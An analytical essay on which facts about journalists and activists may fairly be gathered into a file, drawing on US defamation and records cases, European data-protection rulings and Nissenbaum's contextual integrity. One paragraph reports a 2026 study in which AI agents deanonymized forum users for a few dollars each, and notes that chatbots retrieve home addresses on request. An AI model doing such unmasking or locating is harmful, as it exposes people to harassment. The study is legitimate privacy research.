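# Journalists and activists as partly public people: which of their information is fair to compile

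## What makes a person partly public, and what compiling adds

A partly public person is someone known for work or advocacy on certain matters who holds no office and is otherwise a private individual. Most journalists and activists of any prominence fit this description. Anyone may read, quote or criticize their articles, speeches and stated positions, but their homes, families and daily movements are about as private as anybody else's. Disputes arise when someone compiles separate pieces of information about such a person into a single record. That record is a file, whether companies, governments or private opponents call it a profile, a dossier, a list or a database entry.

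A reporter and a campaigner, both invented, can serve as examples. The reporter has covered a state's water contracts for a regional newspaper for six years and speaks at procurement conferences. Every contractor who bids knows her byline, but hardly anyone outside the trade could name her, and nobody elected or appointed her to anything. The campaigner is a retired chemistry teacher who leads the opposition to a planned waste incinerator. He has testified at hearings, given local radio interviews and accused the operator of hiding emissions data. Before the planning notice went up, few people beyond his old school had heard of him.

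How much scrutiny such people have invited is debatable. *Media Doxing*, a legal article on journalists who unmask private internet users, argues that journalists are public figures because their names are tied to their work much as policies are tied to politicians. It relies on *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), in which the US Supreme Court gave private individuals more protection because they had not taken on roles that invite attention. That seems to stretch the case, which was about what a libel plaintiff must prove. Elmer Gertz, a lawyer for the family of a man killed by a Chicago policeman, won as a private individual despite his part in a public dispute. US law also has an in-between category, limited-purpose public figures, whom courts treat as public only for statements about the controversy they entered.

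What an outsider can learn about the reporter and the teacher falls into four classes:

- Published work and public statements, such as her articles and conference talks, or his testimony and radio interviews.
- Professional facts: employer, job history, funding, office telephone number. The names of the people who pay for the teacher's campaign belong here, as does a fee the reporter once took from a water company.
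- Private-life facts, such as health, relationships, religion or debts.
- Locating facts, which let someone reach the person: home address, relatives and where they work, the school run, the hour at which the teacher walks his dog.

Some facts belong to both a person's private life and their public role. If the reporter's husband sells pumps to the state, his job is a fact about a relative and also a conflict of interest that her readers would want to know about. If the teacher lives four hundred metres from the site and mentions it in every speech, the rough location of his house is part of his argument, though the house number is not.

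Arguments about files on such people also tend to conflate three bodies of law. Defamation law determines who bears the loss from a false statement. It includes the public-figure rules, under which a public figure must prove actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Privacy law governs which true facts someone may publish. Data protection law, most developed in the European Union, governs what an organisation may collect and keep, even if it publishes none of it.

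Suppose the incinerator's operator keeps a file on the teacher with three entries: a false claim that a rival firm pays him, a true record that he was once treated for alcoholism, and his street address. If the operator publishes the false claim, the teacher can sue for defamation, and his status as a public figure affects how much he must prove. Whatever his status, he has no defamation claim over the other two entries, because they are not false. Publishing his medical history raises a question of privacy law, where American courts give publishers considerable freedom. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), which *Media Doxing* also discusses, the Supreme Court protected a broadcaster who aired an illegally intercepted call between union negotiators, because he had taken no part in the interception and the subject was of public concern. Under European data protection law, the operator needs a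 justification for all three entries from the day they are recorded.

So if a court finds that the teacher is a public figure in the incinerator dispute, a libel suit becomes harder for him to win, but that finding doesn't determine whether the operator may list his relatives.

### Public records and practical obscurity

The usual defence of compiling a file on someone is that every item in it was already public. The US Supreme Court rejected a version of that defence in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). The FBI then held criminal-history records, or rap sheets, on more than 24 million people. A CBS correspondent and a press-freedom group requested the records of four members of the Medico family under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which opens federal records to the public. They had a serious reason to ask, because a Pennsylvania commission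 had described the family's company as a legitimate business dominated by organised-crime figures, and the company had allegedly won defence contracts through an improper arrangement with a corrupt congressman.

The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press says its lawsuit began in 1979 and took ten years to reach the Supreme Court. The FBI released the records of three Medicos after they died, two of them during the lawsuit, but refused to release anything on the fourth, Charles. The requesters wanted only matters of public record, meaning arrests, indictments and convictions that a court or police station had already documented. An appeals court sided with them, reasoning that the privacy interest in such facts was minimal at best.

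The Supreme Court reversed. Justice John Paul Stevens began his opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, by observing that people disclose nearly every fact about themselves to somebody at some time. Privacy therefore cannot mean total secrecy, and involves control over how widely a fact spreads. The government had spent money to prepare, index and maintain the rap sheet, which suggested that its contents were not freely available. If they had been, nobody would have needed FOIA to get them. Stevens saw a "vast difference" between the records that someone might find by diligently searching courthouses, county archives and police stations and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information".

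Legislatures had also treated compiled records differently from scattered ones. Forty-seven states restricted access to criminal-history summaries even though the individual events in them were on public record, and Congress had passed the Privacy Act of 1974 largely out of concern about computer data banks. Stevens inferred that Congress recognised a power in compilations that "outstrips the combined power of the bits of information contained within". The Court adopted the government's term "practical obscurity" for the protection a fact has when it is technically public but scattered and hard to find.

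The Court weighed this against only one kind of public interest, that of seeing what the government does. Medico's arrests, if there were any, would have revealed nothing directly about the conduct of the congressman or the Defense Department. It didn't matter that the requesters were journalists, because the FBI would have to give the same records to a landlord, an employer or anyone else who asked. The Court therefore ruled categorically that releasing law enforcement records about a private citizen to a third party is an unwarranted invasion of privacy when the request seeks nothing about the agency's own conduct.

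Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice William Brennan, agreed with the result but objected to the blanket rule. He gave the example of a congressional candidate with a five-year-old tax-fraud conviction, who gives up any interest in keeping it quiet by running for office. The reporter and the teacher fall somewhere between Charles Medico and that candidate. They have sought attention on certain subjects but have not run for office, and neither Stevens nor Blackmun explained how much obscurity they should lose as a result.

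The U.S. Department of Justice's *Reporters Committee Decided Broadly* (1989) called the decision a strikingly broad victory, but the ruling was broad only within the law of government records. In a footnote, the Court distinguished the case from the questions of whether an invasion of privacy might be a tort or might breach the Constitution. The Court refused the CBS correspondent the government's file, but nothing in the ruling would have stopped him from visiting the courthouses and compiling the list by hand.

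In *United States Department of Defense v. Federal Labor Relations Authority* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to home addresses. Two union locals had asked federal agencies for the names and home addresses of the employees they represented. The agencies provided names and work stations but withheld the addresses, a division almost the same as that between professional facts and locating facts. Justice Clarence Thomas granted that telephone directories and voter lists often contain people's addresses, but held that this does not make their interest in controlling such information "dissolve." The case is weaker evidence of how much that interest weighs, because, as Thomas noted, there was almost no relevant public interest on the other side and even a very slight privacy interest would have been enough. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who concurred reluctantly, thought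 that giving a union only names and addresses was far less intrusive than releasing a rap sheet.

European law applies directly to private compilers. In 2008 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that data protection law still covers information that the media have already published. The judges reasoned that a state could otherwise remove protection from data simply by publishing them. In 2014 the same court considered search engine results for a person's name. According to *Google Spain*, a note from the British Society for Computers and Law (SCL), the court reasoned that the list of results gives any user a structured overview of that person, potentially touching a vast number of aspects of private life. A search company may therefore have to remove links from the results for a name even where the linked pages are lawful and stay online. This is the same argument as in the rap-sheet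 case, applied to a private company and to ordinary web pages.

Practical obscurity depends on how much time and money a search takes, and both are falling. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, gave AI agents summaries of what 338 people had posted on Hacker News, a technology forum, after removing names, handles and other direct identifiers. The agents searched the web and named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, mostly abstaining on the rest, at $1 to $4 a profile. These were easy targets, since all of them had linked to their LinkedIn pages in their forum profiles before the researchers hid the links. Lermen and colleagues attribute the change more to lower cost than to greater skill, because a good human investigator would recognise the same clues but would need hours. The experiment tested unmasking, which matters less to a reporter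 who signs her work. But chatbots that retrieve home addresses on request make part of the remaining search trivial for someone who already has her name.

Practical obscurity describes how hard a fact is to find, not who ought to have it, so the concept is compatible with two opposing conclusions. One is that obscurity was only a by-product of bad filing, and that better filing leaves nothing to protect. The other is that the interest in obscurity was real all along and needs rules now that inconvenience no longer protects it.

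### Contextual integrity and one street address

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that sharing information is proper when it follows the norms of the setting in which people first shared it. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) distinguishes this standard from secrecy. For example, clients expect lawyers to disclose their credentials, and constituents expect to see how their representatives vote but assume that no official knows how they voted themselves. Each norm has five parts, and a description that omits any of them is ambiguous: who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what type of information it is, and the condition on which it passes (the "transmission principle"), such as consent, confidence or sale.

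The teacher's street address shows why this is useful. His neighbours have always known it, but now the incinerator's operator is putting it in a file on its critics.

| | Among neighbours | In a file on a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The teacher himself, or someone next door | A researcher whom the operator pays |
| Recipient | People who live on the street or deliver to it | The operator's staff, and anyone to whom they pass the file |
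| Subject | The teacher as a resident | The teacher as an opponent |
| Type of information | Where a neighbour lives | Where to find an opponent |
| Condition of sharing | Mutual: each knows where the others live | One-way, for pay, without his knowledge |

The street name and number are identical in both columns, so "public is public" can sound convincing to anyone who asks only whether the address is secret. Nissenbaum shows what that question misses with the example of a video camera in a public place. Passers-by could always see the people there, but those people could see them back, whereas they cannot see who is watching through the camera. She also argues that data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal details, do not gain the same claim to the contents of someone's trolley as fellow shoppers just because those shoppers can see into it.

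When a new practice breaks an established norm, Nissenbaum presumes in favour of the norm and then weighs the practice by the interests of the people affected, by ethical and political values such as free speech, and by the purposes of the setting. She illustrates the last of these with medicine. Patients who fear leaks lie to their doctors or stay away, so confidentiality serves treatment as well as the patient's feelings. The teacher's case is similar. Planning hearings exist so that planners can hear objections, and some residents will keep quiet if they expect an objection to put their home address in the operator's file. But the weighing can also favour disclosure. If the teacher told the hearing that he lived beside the site but actually lived forty kilometres away, a reporter would have good reason to find out which town he lives in and print it.

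The theory works less well for files about critics than for medical records. Nissenbaum concedes that some norms may be entrenched only because they suit powerful people. There may also be no settled norm between a company and its critic. And the five parts describe how information moves, not what the recipient does with it. The same file could help the operator draft a rebuttal or help somebody frighten the teacher at his door. Nissenbaum's collaborator Anupam Datta has urged her to add use as a sixth part, and she writes that she is increasingly persuaded. That addition seems necessary for files on journalists and activists.

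### Combining lawful facts as ordinary research

Journalists have particular reason to take seriously the objection that combining lawful facts is what research is. Biographers do it, as do people who check a job applicant's references. The water reporter does it every week when she compares company registers with campaign donations and property deeds, and her stories come from the combination. The people who asked for the Medico files were doing the same thing. A general rule against compiling would restrict the reporter's work long before it protected her.

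Two judges of the European Court of Human Rights raised a version of this objection in 2017, in *Satakunnan Markkinapörssi Oy and Satamedia Oy v. Finland*. The information was lawfully available, since Finnish law lets the public consult people's taxable income at local tax offices. The publisher of a newspaper, *Veropörssi*, hired people to collect the figures there by hand and printed the income and assets of 1.2 million people, almost a third of all taxpayers. A partner company offered the data by text message. Finland's data protection authorities prohibited publication in that manner and to that extent, and the companies complained that this violated their freedom of expression. They lost by fifteen votes to two (Voorhoof, 2017).

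The dissenting judges, whose opinion BAILII publishes with the judgment, asked how information available to the public could be unsuitable for publication. No statute limited the quantity, and they asked why 1.2 million names should be too many when 150,000 were not. The majority never named a threshold, so the dissent is hard to answer on that point. The dissenting judges also warned that if authorities may decide what counts as journalism, they can use that power to suppress political speech.

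The majority separated collecting data from publishing it. Compiling data on a particular individual, or publishing it beyond what people would normally foresee, raises a question of private life even if the data are open to the public. Finland also put conditions on access. Visitors to a tax office could not copy the data onto memory sticks, and journalists who asked for digital copies had to state that they would not publish them as a list. But the judges conceded at least half of the objection when they stressed that the Finnish courts had left the companies' collecting alone, as an activity central to press freedom, and had acted only against the bulk release of raw data.

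The Finnish tax lists held a few facts about a great many people, while a file on a critic holds many facts about one. The companies argued that each person "blended in" among so many names. That argument can't apply to a file on one person, so the dispute over 1.2 million or 150,000 names is irrelevant here, and what matters is which facts the compiler combines and who receives them. The teacher, however, has sought attention, as very few of the Finnish taxpayers had. The European court's criteria include how well known a person is, how he has behaved before, and whether a publication contributes to a debate of public interest. All of these favour a file on the teacher's testimony and funding, but they don't remove his privacy in other matters. In *Von Hannover v. Germany* (2004), the same court required judges to weigh privacy even for photographs taken in public places of a well-known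 person with no official function.

The objection shows that combining facts is not wrong in itself, but not that every combination is research. When the reporter compiles a file on a contractor, she has a question (did the donations buy the contract?) and can explain how each entry helps answer it. Likewise, people can use a file of the teacher's testimony, his earlier statements and the names of his backers to check whether he is consistent and whose interests he serves. Adding his daughter's workplace and the time he walks the dog makes him easier to find without making any of his claims easier to check.

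The *Code of Ethics* (2014) of the Society of Professional Journalists, an American body, tells reporters that legal access to information differs from an ethical justification to publish it. It also gives private people more control over information about themselves than public figures "and others who seek power, influence or attention". That phrase probably covers a campaigner, and perhaps a columnist with a following, so the code does not give every partly public person the control it gives private people.

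Researchers often cannot tell which facts will matter until they have gathered far more than they will use. Finnish law addressed this with an exemption that let journalists keep broad background files as long as they did not release them whole. A company that keeps a file on a critic for its own use is not doing journalism, so the exemption does not cover it. The company may never publish anything from the file, so an effective limit would have to apply when it collects the information.

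## Defamation law: when a journalist or activist counts as a public figure

Defamation law applies only when someone passes a false statement on to others, so it cannot directly limit what a company collects about a critic and keeps to itself. It is still a natural place to look for a limit, because American judges have spent sixty years deciding who has taken on a public role and which statements about such people relate to that role. Anyone compiling a file on a partly public person faces much the same questions.

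### From *Sullivan* to *Gertz*

The actual malice rule came from a lawsuit over a 1960 advertisement in the *New York Times*. A committee defending Martin Luther King Jr. had bought a full page to describe police abuses against Black students in Montgomery, Alabama. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, lists several errors in the advertisement. For example, police had arrested King four times, not seven, and had never padlocked the campus dining hall. L.B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police, sued although the advertisement did not name him, and an Alabama jury awarded him $500,000. Truth was the newspaper's only defence under state law, so it did not matter how careful or honest its staff had been.

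The Supreme Court reversed the judgment in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). The justices reasoned that free debate inevitably produces some false statements, and that critics who must guarantee every fact will hold back true statements as well. A public official who sues over a falsehood about official conduct must therefore prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. Carelessness alone is not actual malice, so a publisher who never checked a story still wins unless he seriously doubted it. In 1967 the Court extended the rule to public figures outside government, in suits over stories about a university football coach and a former general.

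The Supreme Court stopped short of a further extension in *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc* (1974). *American Opinion*, the monthly magazine of the anti-communist John Birch Society, warned readers of a conspiracy to discredit local police and replace them with a national force. In 1969 it ran an article on the murder trial of Richard Nuccio, a Chicago policeman. The article accused Gertz, a lawyer, of helping to plan a plot to frame Nuccio, though he represented the victim's family only in its civil suit and had no part in the prosecution. It called him a "Leninist" and a "Communist-fronter" and said he was an official of a Marxist league that he had never joined. It also claimed that his police file took "a big, Irish cop to lift", which implied a criminal record he did not have.

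The article mixed several inventions about Gertz with one detail that had some basis. He had been an officer of the National Lawyers Guild about fifteen years earlier. The article linked the Guild to a planned attack on the Chicago police during the 1968 Democratic convention, but there was no evidence that Gertz or the Guild had helped to plan the demonstrations there. The managing editor checked none of this but added an introduction vouching for the author's "extensive research".

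A jury awarded Gertz $50,000, but the trial judge set the award aside because he had come to think that the actual malice rule covered any discussion of a public issue, whoever the plaintiff was. Three Supreme Court justices took the same view in another case in 1971, but a majority rejected it in *Gertz*.

The Court then had to decide whether Gertz himself was a public figure. He had been an officer of local civic groups, written several books and served on the mayor's housing committees. Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the Court, accepted that this made him well known in some circles but found that he was not generally famous. None of the prospective jurors had ever heard of him. Gertz also had not made himself a public figure in the Nuccio affair, since he attended the coroner's inquest on behalf of a client and never discussed the criminal or civil case with the press. The Court therefore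 treated him as a private individual, who did not have to prove actual malice. It ordered a new trial because the first jury had not been required to find any fault.

Powell gave two reasons for making public figures prove more. The first is that someone whom reporters already quote can contradict a lie publicly, while a private person often has only the courts. The second, which he considered more important, is that public figures usually choose their exposure. People who seek office accept closer scrutiny, and those who "have thrust themselves to the forefront of particular public controversies" to influence the result have invited comment in a similar way. Powell admitted that these generalisations would not fit every public figure, but he preferred a broad rule because weighing each case separately would make the results unpredictable.

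A few people are famous enough to be public figures for all purposes. Prominent journalists and activists mostly are not, so the dispute is usually over whether they are limited-purpose public figures. Of the two invented examples, the water reporter resembles Gertz because she is well known within her profession but hardly known outside it. The chemistry teacher, by contrast, testifies and gives interviews to stop the incinerator.

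### The three steps of *Waldbaum*

*Gertz* described public figures but gave lower courts no procedure for identifying them. Judge Tamm (1980) set one out for the federal appeals court in Washington in *Waldbaum v. Fairchild Publications, Inc*, and many other courts have since used it. Eric Waldbaum had run Greenbelt, the second-largest consumer cooperative in the country. He had fought for unit pricing and open dating in supermarkets and invited the press to meetings he held. When the board dismissed him in 1976, the trade paper *Supermarket News* covered it in five sentences on page 35, and reported that Greenbelt "has been losing money the last year and retrenching". Waldbaum sued, saying this was false. He conceded that he could not prove actual malice, so he could win only if the court found that he was not a public figure.

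Tamm's procedure has three steps:

1. Isolate the controversy. People must already have been debating some specific question whose outcome affects others besides the participants. General public interest in a subject is not enough. Judges may not ask whether the public ought to care, because that would let them set the agenda for debate.
2. Examine the plaintiff's role. A trivial or tangential part does not count. The plaintiff must have been trying to influence the outcome, or have held a position from which a reasonable observer would expect him to.
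3. Ask whether the statement is germane to the plaintiff's participation. Tamm included a person's "talents, education, experience, and motives", since these can affect whether the public should listen to him. A falsehood wholly unrelated to the controversy gets no special protection.

Judges apply these steps from the viewpoint of a reasonable person, regardless of what the editor believed or the plaintiff intended, so that both can predict the plaintiff's status. Tamm wanted this predictability partly for the sake of people deciding whether to speak on a public issue. He wrote that they may stay out of the debate because they don't want aspects of their private lives exposed. Waldbaum lost because he had made himself prominent in the debate over supermarket practices, and the court considered a statement about his cooperative's finances germane to it.

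The teacher's case is fairly easy under this test. The incinerator dispute is real, it affects everyone who lives downwind, and he leads one side of it. If the operator falsely announces that a rival firm pays him, he must prove actual malice because the statement concerns his motives in the dispute. He would sue as a private person over a false announcement that he cheated on his wife, and in most states he would need to show only negligence.

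The reporter is harder to classify. She probably remains a private figure until a particular contract becomes a public dispute in which her reporting plays a large part, because public interest in water procurement is not a controversy in Tamm's sense.

### A reporter at Waco and the head of a think tank

The Supreme Court of Texas had little trouble applying the second step to a reporter in *WFAA-TV, Inc. v. McLemore*, even though reporters mostly cover controversies without trying to decide them. Justice Hankinson (1998) wrote the opinion for a unanimous court. In February 1993, agents of the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms raided the compound of the Branch Davidians, an armed religious sect near Waco. John McLemore, a reporter for the local station KWTX-TV, and his cameraman were the only journalists to follow the agents onto the grounds. They reported live from a gunfight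 that killed four agents and three Davidians.

Two days later a Houston newspaper reporter told the ABC programme *Nightline* that many agents blamed the local media and believed someone had set them up. She named nobody, but KWTX-TV immediately began receiving calls criticising McLemore. The next day WFAA, a Dallas station, repeated her account and showed footage of him at the compound. He sued WFAA for defamation.

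A lower court had defined the controversy as McLemore's personal ethics as a journalist and treated him as a private individual. The Supreme Court of Texas defined it more broadly, as why the raid had failed. As evidence of his role in that controversy, the court noted that he had entered the compound when other reporters stayed outside, that his job gave him continual access to the media, and that he had given interviews in which he spoke of "considerable personal risk" and contrasted himself with colleagues "pinned down in a ditch". The accusation concerned his conduct at the raid, so it was germane to that role. McLemore therefore had to prove actual malice. WFAA's reporter swore that she had believed her reports and explained what they were based on. McLemore offered nothing to contradict her, and he lost.

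How the court defined the controversy seems to have mattered most. If the dispute had been only about McLemore's ethics, the accusation itself would have done much to create it, and the requirement that a debate already exist would have been hard to meet. The interviews matter too, because without them McLemore would have been a reporter doing his job in a dangerous place, with the same access to the media as any working reporter. If that were enough, almost anyone who covered a disputed event at close range would become a public figure in it.

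Activists fit the second step more easily because they do try to influence outcomes, but their cases show how broadly courts can apply the third step. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Gender Equality Organization Leader Is Limited Public Figure*, a post on a law professors' blog, reproduces much of a federal ruling on Nicole Mason, who led the Institute for Women's Policy Research, a think tank. In 2022 *The American Prospect* reported that staff were leaving the institute in large numbers and that former employees blamed Mason for a toxic workplace. The board fired her about two months later. Judge Loren AliKhan found the statements about turnover and staffing false and defamatory enough to support a claim, but Mason also had to show actual malice and could not.

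AliKhan held that Mason was a limited-purpose public figure in the controversy over workplace gender equity, citing her two decades of research and advocacy, her conferences and her public appearances. Mason objected that the article was about the institute's internal affairs, not unequal treatment of men and women. AliKhan found the statements germane because they concerned Mason's experience and her ability to advocate effectively. She described the germaneness requirement as a safeguard against publishers using someone's prominence in one area to excuse careless falsehoods about an unrelated part of their life.

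"Gender equity in the workplace" looks much more like a general concern than the specific question required under Tamm. If the controversy is defined that broadly, nearly everything a campaigner does at work is germane to it. There are good reasons to protect reporting on how the head of an advocacy group treats her staff, but a narrower controversy over the management of the institute would have described the article better. That definition might also have made Mason a private plaintiff, unless the dispute already existed when the article appeared.

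In *Planet Aid, Inc. v. Reveal*, Judge Sidney Thomas (2022) considered a more specific dispute. Reporters had accused a clothing charity and Lisbeth Thomsen, the director of its partner in Malawi, of diverting American aid money. For years before that, newspapers had questioned how the charities used their funds, and Thomsen regularly spoke to the press and employed a public relations team. The trial court found several of the reporters' statements false, but Thomsen and the charity still lost because they could not prove actual malice. An activist may therefore have no remedy for a false accusation about her work, even where courts define the controversy narrowly.

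### People whom others drag into a controversy

The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in *Wolston v. Reader's Digest Association* (1979), a case about a compiled list, that appearing in the news does not make someone a public figure. In 1958 Ilya Wolston, whose aunt and uncle had pleaded guilty to spying, failed to appear before a grand jury investigating Soviet intelligence, having told the authorities he was too depressed to travel. At his contempt hearing, his pregnant wife became hysterical while testifying, and he agreed to plead guilty. Newspapers in Washington and New York ran fifteen stories over six weeks, after which he largely returned to private life.

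Sixteen years later, a book about the KGB included Wolston in a list of "Soviet agents identified in the United States", and its index called him a "Soviet agent in U.S." A note explained that the list consisted of agents who had fled to the Soviet bloc or been convicted of certain offences, including contempt "following espionage indictments". Wolston had been convicted of contempt but never indicted for espionage, so by listing him the compiler used a true record of a minor offence to accuse him falsely of spying.

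The lower courts called Wolston a public figure because he had chosen to ignore a subpoena and must have expected publicity. Justice William Rehnquist disagreed. He wrote that the government had pursued Wolston, and that Wolston had never spoken to the press about the matter or tried to influence anyone's opinion on it. Newsworthiness alone could not make him a public figure. Neither could a criminal conviction, because that would create an "open season" on convicted people.

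In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire*, decided the same year, a US senator had attacked a scientist's federally funded research as wasteful. The Court found that the scientist had not thrust himself into a controversy and lacked the regular access to the media that public figures have, as Jeff Kosseff recounts in *Private or Public?* (2011). A critic therefore cannot make someone a public figure by attacking him and then pointing to the attention that follows. Tamm's first step reflects the same idea. Every disputed article shows that somebody in the press found its subject interesting, so the article itself cannot prove that a controversy existed. If the incinerator's operator ran advertisements against a neighbour who had only signed the teacher's petition, the advertisements would not make her a public figure.

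### Two opposite criticisms, and the Supreme Court in 2026

Justice Neil Gorsuch believes courts now apply the actual malice rule to far too many people. When the Supreme Court declined to reconsider the rule in *Berisha v. Lawson*, Gorsuch (2021) dissented, complaining that private citizens can become public figures on social media overnight. Middle Tennessee State University's *Berisha v. Lawson*, an encyclopedia entry on the case, reports his view that the rule leaves "far more people without redress than anyone could have predicted". In a separate dissent, Justice Clarence Thomas gave the example of Kathrine McKee, who had accused a powerful man of rape. He argued that a woman should not lose her chance to sue for libel because she made such an accusation.

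Published decisions give little support to Gorsuch's complaint about social media. In roughly the fifteen years to 2023, American courts seldom held that posting online had, by itself, turned a private person into a limited-purpose public figure. As they had since *Gertz*, judges looked at whether the person had engaged with the news media to influence a dispute. That should reassure people who merely post a lot, but it should reassure journalists and activists much less, because journalists work in the news media and activists usually need coverage. The teacher probably became a public figure in the incinerator dispute around the time he gave his first radio interview, which would have had the same effect in 1975, before social media existed.

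Gorsuch also believes the rule has encouraged careless publishing. Tofel and Kutner (2022) reply in *A Response to Justice Gorsuch* that there is no credible evidence that *Sullivan* has degraded journalism.

Kosseff would instead make every defamation plaintiff prove actual malice. He argues, in part, that judges classify similar people differently. One court held that the men's basketball coach at the University of San Francisco was a public figure, while another held that the women's coach at the University of the District of Columbia was not. The owners of a Nevada restaurant became public figures by opening to customers, but a New York nightclub owner who had advertised heavily on the radio did not. Kosseff argues that publishers cannot plan around such results, and that small outlets cannot afford to guess wrong when libel trial awards have averaged $556,000 since 1980.

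Kosseff also argues that Powell's first reason no longer separates public people from private ones, because anyone with an internet connection can publish a reply. He concedes that few people may read the reply, but expects the harm to be small where the audience is small. That seems too optimistic, because a false claim on an obscure page does serious damage if the one reader who finds it is an employer searching for the person's name. Under Kosseff's rule Gertz would probably have lost, since both lower courts found no actual malice in an editor who had checked nothing.

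The Supreme Court has adopted neither position. On 29 June 2026 it refused to hear an appeal by Alan Dershowitz, a law professor who accused CNN of distorting an argument he made while defending Donald Trump at his first impeachment trial. Dershowitz had asked the justices to discard the actual malice rule, or at least to limit its use against private citizens whom courts treat as public figures, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court turns away Alan Dershowitz's defamation suit against CNN* (2026). The second request would have mattered most to partly public people. Thomas (2026) wrote in *Dershowitz v. Cable News Network, Inc* that he would have taken the case, and only Gorsuch joined him.

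The Supreme Court needs four votes to hear a case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Still Just Two Votes* (2026) finds no evidence of a third vote to reconsider *Sullivan* and describes it and the later cases as fairly secure, though it notes that Justice Elena Kagan, as a professor in 1993, doubted some of the decisions that extended the rule beyond public officials. Lower-court judges must follow the rule even when they dislike it. Kalmbacher's *'Why we have actual malice'* describes a Florida judge who criticised *Sullivan* at length in 2026 while letting Trump's suit against the BBC proceed, but acknowledged that it "remains good law".

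Libel verdicts can still be very large. Kennedy reports in *Times v. Sullivan* that in August 2026 the *New York Times* lost a libel case for the first time in more than sixty years. The plaintiff, a former college basketball player whom the paper had wrongly placed at the scene of a fatal shooting, was awarded $9.25 million.

### Germaneness as a test for files

The public-figure rules only determine who bears the risk of error in statements about the teacher. They give the operator no right to the teacher's bank records or house number, and privacy law governs liability for publishing true private facts.

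The reasons behind those rules don't apply well to compiling either. Powell saw no constitutional value in false statements of fact, but the Court protects some of them because people who fear being sued over mistakes will also withhold true and important statements. Nobody needs that protection to record where a critic lives. Being able to reply publicly doesn't help someone whose true address has been compiled, because there is nothing to correct, and the teacher can't answer a file he doesn't know exists.

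The argument from voluntary exposure applies partly to compiling information. By campaigning, the teacher has invited what Powell calls "attention and comment", which includes examining his arguments and asking who pays him. Reading that phrase to cover a visit to his house would be a considerable stretch.

The germaneness test is better to borrow, because it applies to one fact and one role at a time. A compiler who used it would not have to decide whether the teacher is "public" in general. His testimony, his qualifications in chemistry and the names of his backers would go into the file, since they help people decide whether to believe him. His treatment for alcoholism and his walks with the dog would stay out. The test also works for facts that belong to both private and public life. The pump salesman's job is germane to his wife's coverage of water contracts, but it would not be if he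 taught piano. The test also addresses Tamm's worry about people who stay silent to protect their private lives, because they would know beforehand what an opponent could fairly record.

The main objection is that a motivated compiler can make almost anything germane. The word "motives" is especially easy to stretch. The operator's researcher could argue that the teacher's drinking affects the reliability of his memory, that his debts make him easy to bribe and that his daughter's employer reveals the family's loyalties. In a libel suit, the plaintiff's lawyer contests such arguments and a judge decides, but when a company compiles a file, the person who wants the entry decides both whether it is relevant and how to define the controversy. Even neutral judges have defined controversies broadly, as in the McLemore and Mason cases. A company that defined the teacher's controversy as "environmental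 policy" could justify recording most of his adult life.

Tamm's first step, insisting on a specific question, is a partial remedy. Limiting the file to "Is the teacher right about the emissions data, and who is paying for his campaign?" would exclude most of what the researcher wants. Requiring the compiler to write the question down before starting and show how each entry bears on it would help, though somebody outside the company would have to check.

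Deciding whether a fact is germane is a more modest judgment than the one Powell objected to. He doubted the wisdom of asking judges to decide which information is relevant to self-government, which would have meant ranking subjects by importance. A company's security department has a much weaker claim to that job than judges do. But to decide whether a fact is germane, the department takes the subject as given and considers only whether the fact is connected with someone's part in it, as courts have done routinely since 1980.

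However, it would be a mistake to borrow all of Tamm's procedure. His first step requires an existing dispute, and investigative reporters often start work before there is one. The water reporter may keep notes on a contractor for a year before anyone else suspects a problem. If she could compile only what was germane to an existing controversy, she could never expose a new one. It would be more workable to let her question determine where she looks, and to apply the test again, more strictly, when she decides what to keep and what to pass on.

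Libel courts have also had no reason to consider how precise a germane fact should be. The teacher uses how far he lives from the site as part of his argument, so an opponent may fairly check the distance but has no need to keep the house number afterwards. The test works here if the compiler applies it to each level of detail and not to "where he lives" as a whole.

The germaneness test does not work for facts that are both germane and dangerous. Suppose the campaign's committee meets in the teacher's kitchen every Tuesday at seven. Who attends and what they plan is obviously relevant to the dispute, but the same entry tells anyone who reads it where and when to find him. A compiler has good reason to leave out facts that fail the test, but germaneness alone cannot justify including one. Before recording the Tuesday meetings, the compiler would also have to consider who will see the file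 and what they might do with it.

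## Privacy law: the exposure of Khadija Ismayilova's private life

Privacy law also covers true facts, which defamation law ignores. Khadija Ismayilova, an investigative journalist in Azerbaijan, had her private life exposed within about seven weeks in 2012. Somebody put footage from her bedroom online, newspapers close to the government criticised her morals, and the prosecutors responsible for finding the culprits published her address and the names of her friends. She complained to the European Court of Human Rights, and her cases involved both Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and Article 10, which protects freedom of expression.

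### The cameras and the threat

Ismayilova worked for the Azerbaijani service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty and had reported on the business interests of the president's family. On 7 March 2012 she received a letter, posted in Moscow, with six stills from a hidden-camera video of her and her then boyfriend in her bedroom. The sender told her to stop what she was doing or face public shame. She announced the same day that she would carry on. A week later somebody posted the video on a website whose name imitated an opposition party's.

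With the help of friends, she then found more cameras in her flat and a second telephone line for sending the footage out. By her account, an engineer from the state-owned telephone company admitted in front of investigators that he had installed the line in July 2011 on his supervisor's instructions. Her reporting on the president's daughters had appeared the month before. She said the investigator tore up his notes and wrote a new record that left out what the engineer had said.

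In *Khadija Ismayilova v. Azerbaijan* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights could not establish beyond reasonable doubt that the state was behind the filming, although it said it had concerns about this. It therefore asked whether the authorities had properly tried to find out who was responsible. Article 8 requires them to try after an intrusion this serious, even if the culprits are private individuals. The government could not show that anybody had properly questioned the engineer, traced the sender of the letter or identified the owners of the websites that carried the videos. All seven judges found a violation.

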